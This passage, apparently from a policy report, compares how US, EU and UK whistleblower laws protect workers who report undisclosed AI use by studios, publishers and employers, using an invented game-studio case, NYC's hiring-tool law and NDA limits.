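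False tips may be harder to reject when they concern AI. The economic model in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* implies that severe retaliation calls for both larger rewards and tougher penalties for false reports, and that reward schemes don't work if courts make too many mistakes. Accounting fraud usually leaves financial records for a court to examine, but a claim that an editor never read an article may come down to one person's word against another's. A studio that kept no early drafts could also struggle to prove that people wrote its script. A public accusation can hurt a small studio's sales even if the store later rejects it. Large rewards would therefore be safer for breaches that documents can prove than for those that depend on memory.

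The other common objection is that people will go straight to a regulator for the money instead of letting the firm fix the problem. In the 2019 version of their paper, Dey and colleagues found that only half of the whistleblowers had reported internally before contacting the regulator. People were less likely to report internally at badly governed firms, which were also less likely to investigate complaints and more likely to retaliate. Going straight to the regulator may have been sensible in those cases. The later version, which covers about 5,000 lawsuits, found no evidence that rewards led people to skip internal reporting, according to a law firm's summary in Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *Whistleblower News & Articles*.

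Employees who report internally also risk retaliation. Whistleblower Network News' *International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to Be Unsubstantiated* cites an advocacy group's finding that 92% of retaliation cases arose from internal reports. A rule requiring people to report to the firm first would therefore expose many of them to retaliation before any regulator had heard from them. The figure does not prove that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting, because most people may report internally first.

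How much the objection matters depends on who is hiding the AI use. If a copywriter is secretly using a chatbot, the publisher is being deceived too, and a colleague who tells a manager may get the problem fixed within a day. If the producer ticked "no AI" knowing it was false, telling the producer gives the studio time to delete the chatbot logs and find out who else knows.

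## Which laws protect a worker who reports undisclosed AI use

Whistleblower laws can make reporting less costly. They rarely stop a firm from punishing a worker, but they let the worker claim compensation or reinstatement afterwards. They shield only some reports, known as protected disclosures, and a report has to pass three tests to qualify:

1. Person: does the law cover someone who works for the firm in this way?
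2. Subject: does it cover this kind of wrongdoing?
3. Recipient: does it cover reports to this person or organisation?

A report that fails one test normally gets no protection, even if it easily passes the other two.

Suppose the freelance writer in the invented case emails the store about the chatbot's dialogue. The studio, which had ticked "no AI", works out who told the store and stops hiring her. She could fail all three tests, because she is not an employee, the studio broke the store's rule but may not have broken a statute, and she reported to a private company instead of a public authority.

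Her position changes if she is on the studio's payroll. It also changes if the studio advertised the game as "written entirely by people", because consumer-protection statutes generally forbid false claims that help to sell a product. Most of the laws below require only that she reasonably believed there was a breach, so she would not have to prove that a court would find the advert misleading.

### The federal bill on AI whistleblowers

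The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal protections for private-sector workers are generally tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add protections covering AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 as S. 1792, with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the House version is H.R. 3460.

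The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would apply to firms that only use AI as well as to AI labs, although supporters usually present the bill as protection for people at the labs. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a worker for their work, which includes game studios, publishers and law firms. It covers any violation of federal law "related to or committed during the development, deployment, or use" of AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs, describes the bill in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* as protecting those "developing and deploying AI". Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, noticed the bill's reach early and suggested in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* that industry groups might want to comment on it because it could cover every employer that uses AI tools.

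A studio whose writers used a chatbot built into their word processor could argue that the bill did not apply, because its definition of an "artificial system" excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. That argument could well fail, because the bill separately counts techniques such as machine learning as AI and does not repeat the exclusion there.

The writer would pass the person test as an employee or freelancer, even after leaving. She might fail it if an agency had supplied her to the studio, because the agency would be paying her. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis from two groups that support the bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) find a similar gap for researchers who test a lab's models while working for another organisation.

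The subject test is harder for her to meet. Apart from security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, the bill covers only violations of federal law and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A tavern scene written by a chatbot poses no such danger, so she would need to identify a federal law that the studio had broken. The best candidate is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. She would have a good argument if the studio had advertised the writing as human, but a weaker one if it had only left a label off the store page, because she would have to argue that buyers took the missing label as a promise.

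Her email to the store would fail the recipient test in any case, because the bill does not list business partners as recipients. It protects reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General and Congress, and to supervisors or colleagues with the power to act. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it would not protect disclosures to the media either. If she had told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about the false advert instead, she would probably have passed all three tests.

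A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. She would have to show that her report contributed to the retaliation, even if it was not the only cause. Remedies would include reinstatement, compensation and double back pay. An employee who earned $5,000 a month and was out of work for ten months would get $100,000 in back pay plus interest.

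These remedies suit employees better than freelancers. A freelancer has no salary on which to base back pay, so she would probably depend more on compensation for lost commissions. The bill's ban on blacklisting applies to her employer, and another studio that quietly decided not to hire her would not have been her employer.

### State-law violations and other gaps in the bill

In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues criticised the bill for omitting violations of state law. States have passed AI laws faster than Congress has, so a worker could report a clear breach of a state AI law and get no protection under the bill. They propose extending the bill to state laws on the development, deployment or use of AI, and adding state regulators and attorneys general to the list of recipients. They cite the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects federal employees who report a violation of "any law,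 rule, or regulation", but acknowledge that covering state law in a federal statute would create legal complications.

The omission may matter even more at deployers than at labs, because US laws requiring firms to disclose AI use are more likely to be state laws than federal ones. For example, a New York law signed in December 2025 requires many adverts to disclose AI-generated performers. If an advertising agency broke that law and a designer told the state's attorney general, the designer would have to argue that the advert was also deceptive under federal law to qualify for federal protection. New York's own whistleblower statute would probably protect the designer anyway, so the omission matters most to workers whose state has a disclosure rule but weak whistleblower protection.

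The bill also doesn't expressly protect workers who refuse to break the law. If a producer told an assistant to upload an advert they both knew was false, the assistant could safely report the instruction but might not be protected for refusing it. Gitau and colleagues would protect workers who refuse, workers who help a colleague who reports, and workers who go public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

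None of this protection is in force. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both versions of the bill as "Introduced" on 3 August 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The 2025 bill already covered contractors, although they say the amendment added them.

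The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released the same month by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law related to AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws on AI development for three years, but it would leave laws of general applicability in place, which should include ordinary state whistleblower statutes. The two representatives later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers audits, incident reports and dangerous models. Steptoe's summary of that bill lists no whistleblower protections.

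Some supporters of AI legislation do not seem to prioritise whistleblowers. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations called for binding safety standards and independent audits as a minimum, and mentioned whistleblower protections only among other measures that deserved attention. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful models, by 4 December. Even if one passed, rules for frontier models would do little to protect a writer at a game studio who reported undisclosed AI use.

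### State laws on frontier AI

California already has a whistleblower law for AI, but it protects few of the workers who might report undisclosed AI use. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some employees of frontier developers, companies that train models with a very large amount of computing power. Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, writes that it protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" and leaves out contractors. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

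The range of subjects that SB 53 covers is just as narrow. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a serious danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Undisclosed AI-written dialogue in a role-playing game does not qualify, and neither does much of the harm that labs themselves might cause. Gantt gives the example of chatbots that contribute to psychotic episodes, which would probably fall short of SB 53's threshold but could count as a danger to public health under the federal bill.

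For lab staff who do qualify, SB 53 stops companies from using contracts to prevent covered reports and requires some companies to set up anonymous reporting channels. But in the Bloomberg Government opinion article *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), two lawyers from a whistleblower firm object that, unlike other California laws, SB 53 does not expressly let whistleblowers recover compensation for economic harm or emotional distress.

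New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate developers of frontier models. Neither law sets disclosure rules for studios that only buy access to a chatbot, so the writer could not rely on them. Her best protection in the United States comes from older laws not written for AI.

### General whistleblower laws in California and New York

California Labor Code section 1102.5 applies to employers of every kind. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule or regulation. They can report to a government or law enforcement agency, to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation.

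An employee of a Californian studio who reported the false "written entirely by people" advert to the state's attorney general would therefore be well protected. If she were dismissed, she would have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The studio would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Section 1102.5 protects employees, not independent contractors. The studio cannot make the writer a contractor just by calling her a freelancer in her contract, because California looks at how people actually work. But a writer who works from home for several studios and sets her own hours may well be a contractor, and then the law would not protect her. This matters in games and publishing, where firms often hire freelancers for writing, translation and illustration.

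New York gives freelancers more protection. Since January 2022, New York Labor Law section 740 has covered former employees and individual contractors who carry out work for an employer's business and are not employers themselves. It protects them when they report anything they reasonably believe breaks a law, rule or regulation, or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The definition of a law includes court rulings and orders, so the section could cover a paralegal who reports that a firm has disobeyed a judge's order to disclose AI use. Lawyers who complain about their own firms can also rely on case law.

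A New York worker normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. But the writer can go directly to the authorities if she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows about the breach and will not correct it. This would apply, for example, if the supervisor were a producer who approved the false advert himself. She can also go directly if she reasonably fears that the employer will destroy evidence.

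A New York freelancer who reported the advert to the attorney general would probably pass all three tests. But they would get no protection for emailing the store about the "no AI" answer, because the store is not a public body and its disclosure form is not a law.

### Listed companies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 may protect employees of companies with shares on a US stock exchange. It covers reports of securities, mail, wire and bank fraud, violations of SEC rules, and violations of other federal law on fraud against shareholders. Employees can report to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, or someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

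A false store form would rarely qualify on its own. But if a listed publisher told investors that it had kept generative AI out of its games, and that this set it apart from its competitors, a staff writer who knew the claim was false could report possible securities fraud. If she reported it to the SEC, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 might protect her too. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that AI workers can use that law when a listed or SEC-registered company breaks securities law in deploying or marketing its technology.

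Whether Sarbanes-Oxley protects workers can depend on who employs them. Gitau and colleagues write that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary rather than its listed parent. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later confirmed in Lawson v. FMR that the law also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. A writer employed by an outside agency may therefore qualify, but a self-employed writer is less certain to, since the law refers to employees.

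### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower Directive protects freelancers much better, because it covers the self-employed. Member states apply it through national laws, which must provide at least the protection it requires and can go further. A worker can report through the firm's internal channel or go straight to a public authority. Companies with 50 or more workers generally have to set up an internal channel, so a small studio may not have one.

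A person can also go public if they have already reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action in time, normally within three months. They can go public without waiting only if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, if reporting to the authority would expose them to retaliation, or if such a report has little prospect of success because, for example, someone may destroy the evidence. A writer who went straight to a newspaper because she expected it to act faster would not meet these conditions.

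Once a worker shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the court must presume retaliation, and the firm has to prove that it had other good reasons for its actions. The Directive's examples of retaliation include blacklisting and ending a contract for services early, both of which affect freelancers. If a studio cancelled the writer's contract a month after her report, it would have to justify the decision. But she might struggle to show that she had lost work she would otherwise have received if the studio just never offered her another contract.

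Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the labelling duties in Article 50. Before then, someone reporting a problem with AI had to connect it to an area of law the Directive already covered, such as consumer protection, product safety or privacy. Article 87 covers duties on deployers as well as on labs, so it applies to many more workplaces than SB 53.

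This protection does not cover a report about the hidden dialogue, because the AI Act's rule on text does not extend to fiction. But suppose the same writer freelances for a local news site and learns that it publishes unlabelled AI summaries of council meetings that nobody has checked, which breaks Article 50. If she told the national market surveillance authority, she would pass the person, subject and recipient tests. The law fits the argument that enforcement depends on insiders most closely here, because it protects the people who know what outsiders cannot observe.

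For the game, she would have to rely on consumer law. The Directive covers breaches of the EU's rules against unfair commercial practices, which forbid misleading buyers about a product's main characteristics. The "written entirely by people" advert would probably count as a breach. The false "no AI" answer might too, if she could reasonably believe the missing label misled buyers. Even then, she would need to tell the right recipient. The store is neither a public authority nor the studio's internal channel, and emailing it does not make the information public.

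### The United Kingdom

British law covers many kinds of wrongdoing but leaves out many freelancers. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added protection for whistleblowers to the Employment Rights Act 1996. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety.

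The list also includes a failure to comply with "any legal obligation". In Parkins v Sodexho, an appeal tribunal held that this could include an obligation under a contract. That case concerned the worker's own contract, and Parliament later added the public-interest requirement partly to exclude purely personal disputes. But a studio's agreement with a store is also a contract, and a false answer about AI use could mislead thousands of buyers. An employee of a British studio therefore has a reasonable argument that even a breach of the store's rules passes the subject test.

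The recipient test would be harder for the employee to meet, but they could still meet it. The law protects reports to the employer most readily, followed by reports to regulators on an official list. To be protected when reporting to anyone else, such as a store or a journalist, the worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and have a good reason for not using the usual channels, such as a reasonable fear of retaliation. The report must also be reasonable overall, given how serious the breach is and who receives the information. A tribunal might find it more reasonable to email the store privately than to post the chatbot's prompts on social media.

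The law probably would not protect the freelance writer. It covers employees, agency workers and some other people who do the work personally, but not someone running a business whose clients are the firms that hire her. A writer who spends most of her week under one studio's direction might count as a worker, but a translator with four regular clients probably would not, in which case any of them could drop her for reporting them without breaking this law.

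### What confidentiality agreements can forbid

Many games and publishing workers sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). An NDA can usually forbid them to reveal an unannounced title, a plot or a studio's methods to the press or the public. It may also forbid them to reveal which AI tools the studio uses. However, it generally cannot take away protection that a whistleblower statute gives.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. If the studio's method of generating dialogue is a trade secret, the writer can describe it confidentially to the FTC, or ask her own lawyer whether the studio has broken the law. If an employer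 leaves notice of this immunity out of a worker's confidentiality agreement, it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that worker under the Act.

The immunity does not cover disclosures to stores or journalists, and breaking a store's rule is not in itself a violation of law. It also does not stop a studio from dropping her, because it protects her only against trade-secret claims, not retaliation. If she sends the store pages of an unreleased script as proof, the studio could sue her for breaking the NDA as well as for disclosing secrets. The studio might not sue, since a lawsuit would publicise the AI use it wanted to hide.

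Other laws restrict NDAs more directly. California bars employers from adopting any rule or policy that prevents employees from reporting suspected violations of law to the government. British law voids an agreement to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Under the EU Directive, a person who reports properly is not liable for breaking a confidentiality clause if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

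An unenforceable clause can still keep people quiet. Bullock and Arnold note that the threat of a lawsuit may deter even someone who would win it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a US government report which found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting because employees do not know the clauses are unenforceable. The federal AI bill would stop a company from enforcing such a clause against a protected report, but would not punish the company for writing it. By contrast, the SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits even imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the SEC. The agency brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that led to an $18 million penalty.

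Much of the debate about NDAs comes from AI labs. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Game writers rarely have shares to lose, but studios can still invoke their NDAs. Saber's chief executive accused Stella Sacco of violating a confidentiality clause after she made her complaint in a public post. None of the American laws described above clearly protects such a post, even if everything in it is true.

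### Why employers want secrecy before release

Firms have legitimate reasons to keep unfinished work secret. A studio may spend years and millions of dollars on a game whose story or main feature a competitor could copy. It may have promised secrecy to a film company that licensed the characters, or planned its advertising around a surprise announcement. A publisher that lets a manuscript leak may harm the author more than itself. Bullock and Arnold similarly warn that an overly broad whistleblower law could let disgruntled lab employees take technical secrets to competitors.

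Early reports about AI can also mislead. A writer who leaves halfway through a project may know that a chatbot drafted the dialogue, but not that people later rewrote it. If she goes public, she may damage a game that contains no AI text. Saber's explanation that it was waiting until its AI features were final is plausible in general, whether or not it is true of Saber's game.

These are good reasons to restrict leaks to the public, but much weaker reasons to prevent confidential reports. A regulator can keep the plot secret while it checks whether an advert is false. The case for secrecy also weakens once the game is released, because anyone can play it and buyers have already relied on what the studio told them. A law can therefore reasonably protect reports to authorities more readily than posts on social media.

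The compromise works only if an authority is responsible for the rule. No public authority enforces Steam's disclosure form itself, so a writer who follows the official route may be told that the matter is between the studio and the store. The store is the organisation that can act on her report, but almost none of these laws recognise it as a recipient.

### How the laws compare

The last two columns of the table show how each law applies to two variations on the invented case. In one, a freelancer tells the store about the false "no AI" answer. In the other, an employee tells a consumer regulator about the false claim that people wrote the whole game.

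| Law | Person | Subject | Recipient | Freelancer tells the store | Employee tells a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill, not yet law) | Employees and contractors, past or present | Federal law, serious dangers and AI security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers | No | Probably |
| California SB 53 | Some employees of frontier labs | Breaches of SB 53 and catastrophic risks | Certain authorities and colleagues | No | No |
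| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Federal, state and local law | Government agencies, managers and colleagues who can act | No | Yes |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees and many contractors, past or present | Any law, or a danger to public health or safety | Managers and public bodies | No | Yes, usually after trying to tell the employer |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Securities fraud and certain other frauds | Federal agencies, Congress and managers | No | Only if it involves a listed company and a type of fraud that the Act covers |
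| EU Directive and Article 87 | Employees, freelancers and former workers | Listed areas of EU law, now including the AI Act | The firm, authorities and, under conditions, the public | No | Yes |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Employees and some other workers | Any legal obligation, if reporting is in the public interest | The employer, listed regulators and, under conditions, others | No | Yes |

No law in the table protects the freelancer who tells the store, although the store is the party that the studio deceived and that can remove the game. Being an employee would probably help her only in Britain, where she could argue that the store's rules are a legal obligation and that emailing the store was reasonable.

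Breaches of private contracts have the same problem. Suppose a publisher promises to ask an author before using AI for a cover, and a designer tells the author that the publisher broke that promise. The author can sue the publisher, but outside Britain these laws don't clearly protect the designer unless the publisher's conduct also broke a statute and the designer reported it to a recipient that the law covers. The author could have asked for a clause forbidding the publisher to punish staff who reveal such a breach, and a store could impose the same condition on studios. The workers might not be able to enforce that clause themselves, but the author or the store could.

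## Where reports go and what happens to them

In the invented case, the store can remove the game, but almost no law protects the freelance writer who tells the store about the false answer. She might be better protected if she reported to someone else, but that recipient might lack the power to act or take a year or more to do so.

| Recipient | What it can check | What it can impose | How exposed the reporter is |
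|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Its own drafts, chatbot accounts and emails | A label, a correction or discipline | Very, if managers approved the AI use |
| A regulator | Any records it can legally demand | Fines and orders, if a statute applies | Less, since many laws protect such reports |
| A sales platform | The product and the seller's answers | Removal from sale | Dependent on the platform's discretion |
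| The press or social media | Documents and other witnesses | Only bad publicity | Very in a signed post, less as an anonymous source |
| A union | Members' accounts, and the firm's evidence in arbitration | Whatever the contract allows | Less, since the union can complain in its own name |

### The firm itself

The firm can check a report more easily than any outsider can. It can open the drafts, look up who has a chatbot account and ask the editor what happened. Under the EU's whistleblower Directive, a firm with an internal channel must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within about three months, tell the person who made it what the firm has done.

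The Directive also requires an impartial person or department to follow up the report, which is hard to arrange if the chief executive approved the AI use. Staff may do better by complaining together, as Simon & Schuster employees did about monitoring software, because a firm cannot easily ignore a group or single out one member for punishment.

A written report can be useful later even if the firm ignores it. If a studio tells the store that its "no AI" answer was an oversight, a dated email warning the producer would be good evidence that it was not.

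### New York City's law on hiring tools

A regulator that can demand records still needs a reason to look at a particular firm. New York City relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, employers using these tools have had to commission an independent audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

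The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio, but publishing a low one could lead to a lawsuit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 audits and 12 notices. The researchers suggested that lawyers may see breaking the law as less risky for a company than publishing evidence of bias.

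A missing audit doesn't prove a breach, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily. That means using its output alone, giving that output more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule a human decision. Suppose a bank's software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter interviews from the top 50. Whether the law applies may depend on how the recruiter uses the ranking, such as whether they ever look further down the list.

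The applicant ranked 600th gets an ordinary rejection email. She can't complain about a tool she doesn't know exists, and she was supposed to learn about it from the notice. An employer that breaks the law by leaving out the notice therefore also keeps her from complaining. If she finds no audit on the bank's website, the bank may have no tool, a tool the law doesn't cover, or a covered tool it is hiding.

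The recruiter is in a much better position to complain. New York's whistleblower statute would probably protect the recruiter for telling the city, because it also covers violations of local laws. But few people of any kind complained. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection told the council in June that the department had not received a significant number of complaints, was not an expert in AI, and had received no new resources to enforce the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, puts the total at two complaints in two years.

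### What the state's auditors found

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, concluded that the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective. That makes it hard to believe that nearly every employer was obeying the law, even though there were only two complaints.

The auditors tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's helpline. According to DLA Piper, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools (9 of 12, according to the vendor's blog) never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

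The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one breach, while the auditors found at least 17 potential ones, concerning, for example, the independence of the bias auditors, the data they used and where companies posted the results. Several of the 17 could involve the same company.

All 32 companies had already published audits, and the department had taken their names from work by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so neither review could catch an employer that used a tool without disclosing it. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) concludes that regulators can often detect breaches of this law only through structured reviews, because individual complaints rarely reveal them. This is convincing for flawed audits, which anyone with the right training can read. To find a hidden tool, a reviewer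 would need another lead, such as a software supplier's customer list or a recruiter willing to talk. The state's auditors looked for such leads in discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

The city accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools when it investigates. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without them, or to investigate all the potential breaches the auditors had found. It cited limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though a department that waits for complaints would have little evidence either way.

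The department has since become more active. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly ran consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. In February the department inspected employment agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 businesses, according to NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers* (2026). The campaign was not about AI, but the department could check for hidden hiring tools in a similar way. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees, but none of these steps penalizes a firm for a hidden tool.

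Other states are adopting notice rules with the same weakness. Illinois has required employers to tell employees about AI in employment decisions since January 2026, though it has postponed the detailed rules, and Connecticut's notice requirement starts in October 2027. An employee who never receives the notice may not know there is anything to report.

### The EU's reporting tool

In late November 2025 the European Commission launched a reporting tool at its AI Office, which supervises the most widely used AI models. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it to upload documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. This is an advantage over an anonymous letter, because an investigator who needs another document can ask for it.

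The EU's AI Act whistleblower tool is mainly for people at AI developers. The European Commission's official page, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, describes it as open to people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems within the AI Office's remit. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, adds deployers of systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Under that wording, staff at a news site that uses a lab's own chatbot could perhaps argue that they qualify, because the AI Office supervises some systems built by the same company as the underlying model.

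National authorities are still the safer choice for a report about unlabelled news summaries. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* says that the Commission's tool does not replace national enforcement and that the right channel depends on which duty the firm broke. A writer who chooses the wrong channel may lose time while the firm deletes its records.

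The Commission's page gives no figures for reports received or breaches found, so it is unclear how well the tool works. People may have been wary of using it at first. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes that legal protection for people who used the tool would begin only in August 2026, so for the first eight months they had to rely largely on anonymity. The public can use a separate complaints tool, but it requires a name and contact details.

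### When consumer law can punish hidden AI use

A consumer regulator can sometimes act even if no rule mentions AI. Since 1983 the FTC has treated a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. US agencies including the FTC affirmed in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to other practices.

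A false claim, such as the "written entirely by people" advert, is easier to punish than a half-truth. A half-truth would be the studio advertising its "award-winning writers" when they wrote the main story and a chatbot wrote everything else. The advert is accurate, but buyers may reasonably think those writers wrote the whole script.

Firms that say nothing about their AI use are the hardest to punish, because buyers have less reason to assume that a person did the work as AI use spreads. On Steam, though, the spread of AI labels could help the regulator. One new game in three carries a label, so buyers may take a missing label to mean that a game contains no AI.

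Whether a consumer law applies also depends on who was deceived. New York City's main consumer law covers deceptive practices in selling consumer goods and services, so it could protect someone who buys a novel but probably not an author whose publisher secretly used AI for the cover. The author would have to rely on the contract.

Where the law does apply, a regulator can obtain proof that players and journalists cannot. WilmerHale notes that New York's commissioner can issue subpoenas and the department can sue for restitution and civil penalties. The UNCAP Act, a bill introduced on 12 November 2026, would let the department act faster against practices that unfairly exploit a consumer's lack of knowledge. If the council passes it, the department might have a better case against firms that don't disclose their use of AI.

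### Sales platforms

A game store can ask a studio for an explanation before deciding whether to remove its game, but it can't subpoena the studio's drafts. It also has to consider that a complaint may come from a competitor or an angry former employee.

An insider can sometimes report a breach without revealing that they are an insider. Suppose the freelance writer knows that a chatbot's reply is still in the game's third tavern. Once the game is on sale, she can report the reply as any customer would, and the store can check the game to confirm it. Even if the studio learns of the report, any player could have sent it.

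This doesn't work if editors have polished the dialogue. The store would then need early drafts or emails, which only a few people may have had. It could rely less on those people by requiring studios to keep drafts and produce them on request, much as Éditions du Boréal gathered Thélyson Orélien's working files. Small studios might reasonably object to the extra work, so a store could request drafts only when it already had some evidence.

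### Why insiders go to the press

Much secret AI use breaks no rule that an authority could enforce. The publishing workers who spoke to WIRED could not have asked a regulator to punish an unlabelled blurb, but the article could reach authors, who can check their contracts, and agents, who can negotiate better ones. A reporter can also combine several people's accounts, each of which would be easy to dismiss alone.

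Publicity also works quickly. Saber added an AI label within three days of Stella Sacco's post, while formal complaints can take more than a year. But a firm under public pressure may answer only the most embarrassing part of an accusation, and neither reporters nor social media users can force it to hand over its records.

An insider can post on social media without an editor's approval, but the post usually identifies them. A reporter can withhold a source's name and check the story before publishing it. Most whistleblower laws protect public disclosures only under strict conditions, if at all, so an insider who goes public first may lose protection they would have had if they had reported to an authority.

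### What separates proof from suspicion

A sound report has to establish that the firm used AI, that the result reached the product or otherwise fell under a rule, and that the firm failed to disclose it. A screenshot of a chatbot writing tavern dialogue shows only the first. The insider would also need the matching lines from the released game and a dated copy of the store page showing no AI label.

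Emails are particularly useful for showing what managers knew. A producer might have written, "use the chatbot for the side quests and leave the AI box blank". Someone could forge or crop a screenshot of that email, so a reporter would want the original message with its technical data, or another recipient who could confirm it.

If a file's version history shows 900 finished words appearing within one second, that suggests someone pasted them in, though perhaps from another document that a person wrote. If later versions show an editor changing every line, the same file could show that the studio didn't ship the chatbot's text. An informant should therefore look for the last version as well as the first. Copying files can breach a confidentiality agreement, so it may be safer to note where they are and let a regulator request them.

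Without such evidence, people can easily accuse the wrong person. In December 2022 the moderators of r/Art, a Reddit forum with more than 20 million members, banned the illustrator Ben Moran because they thought a painting was AI-generated. Moran had painted it for a book cover and offered to share the working files. A moderator replied that the picture looked so much like AI that it didn't matter whether Moran had painted it, and suggested finding a different style.

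Moran's accusers were outsiders judging a finished picture. An insider is less likely to mistake human work for AI output, but may not know that colleagues later replaced a chatbot's draft. Asking the firm for comment and for its file history before publishing would prevent many such errors.

### The Politico arbitration

A union can use what its members see to enforce its contract. Journalists at the news site Politico and its sister site E&E News did this through their union, the PEN Guild. Their first contract, from 2024, requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect people's jobs or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

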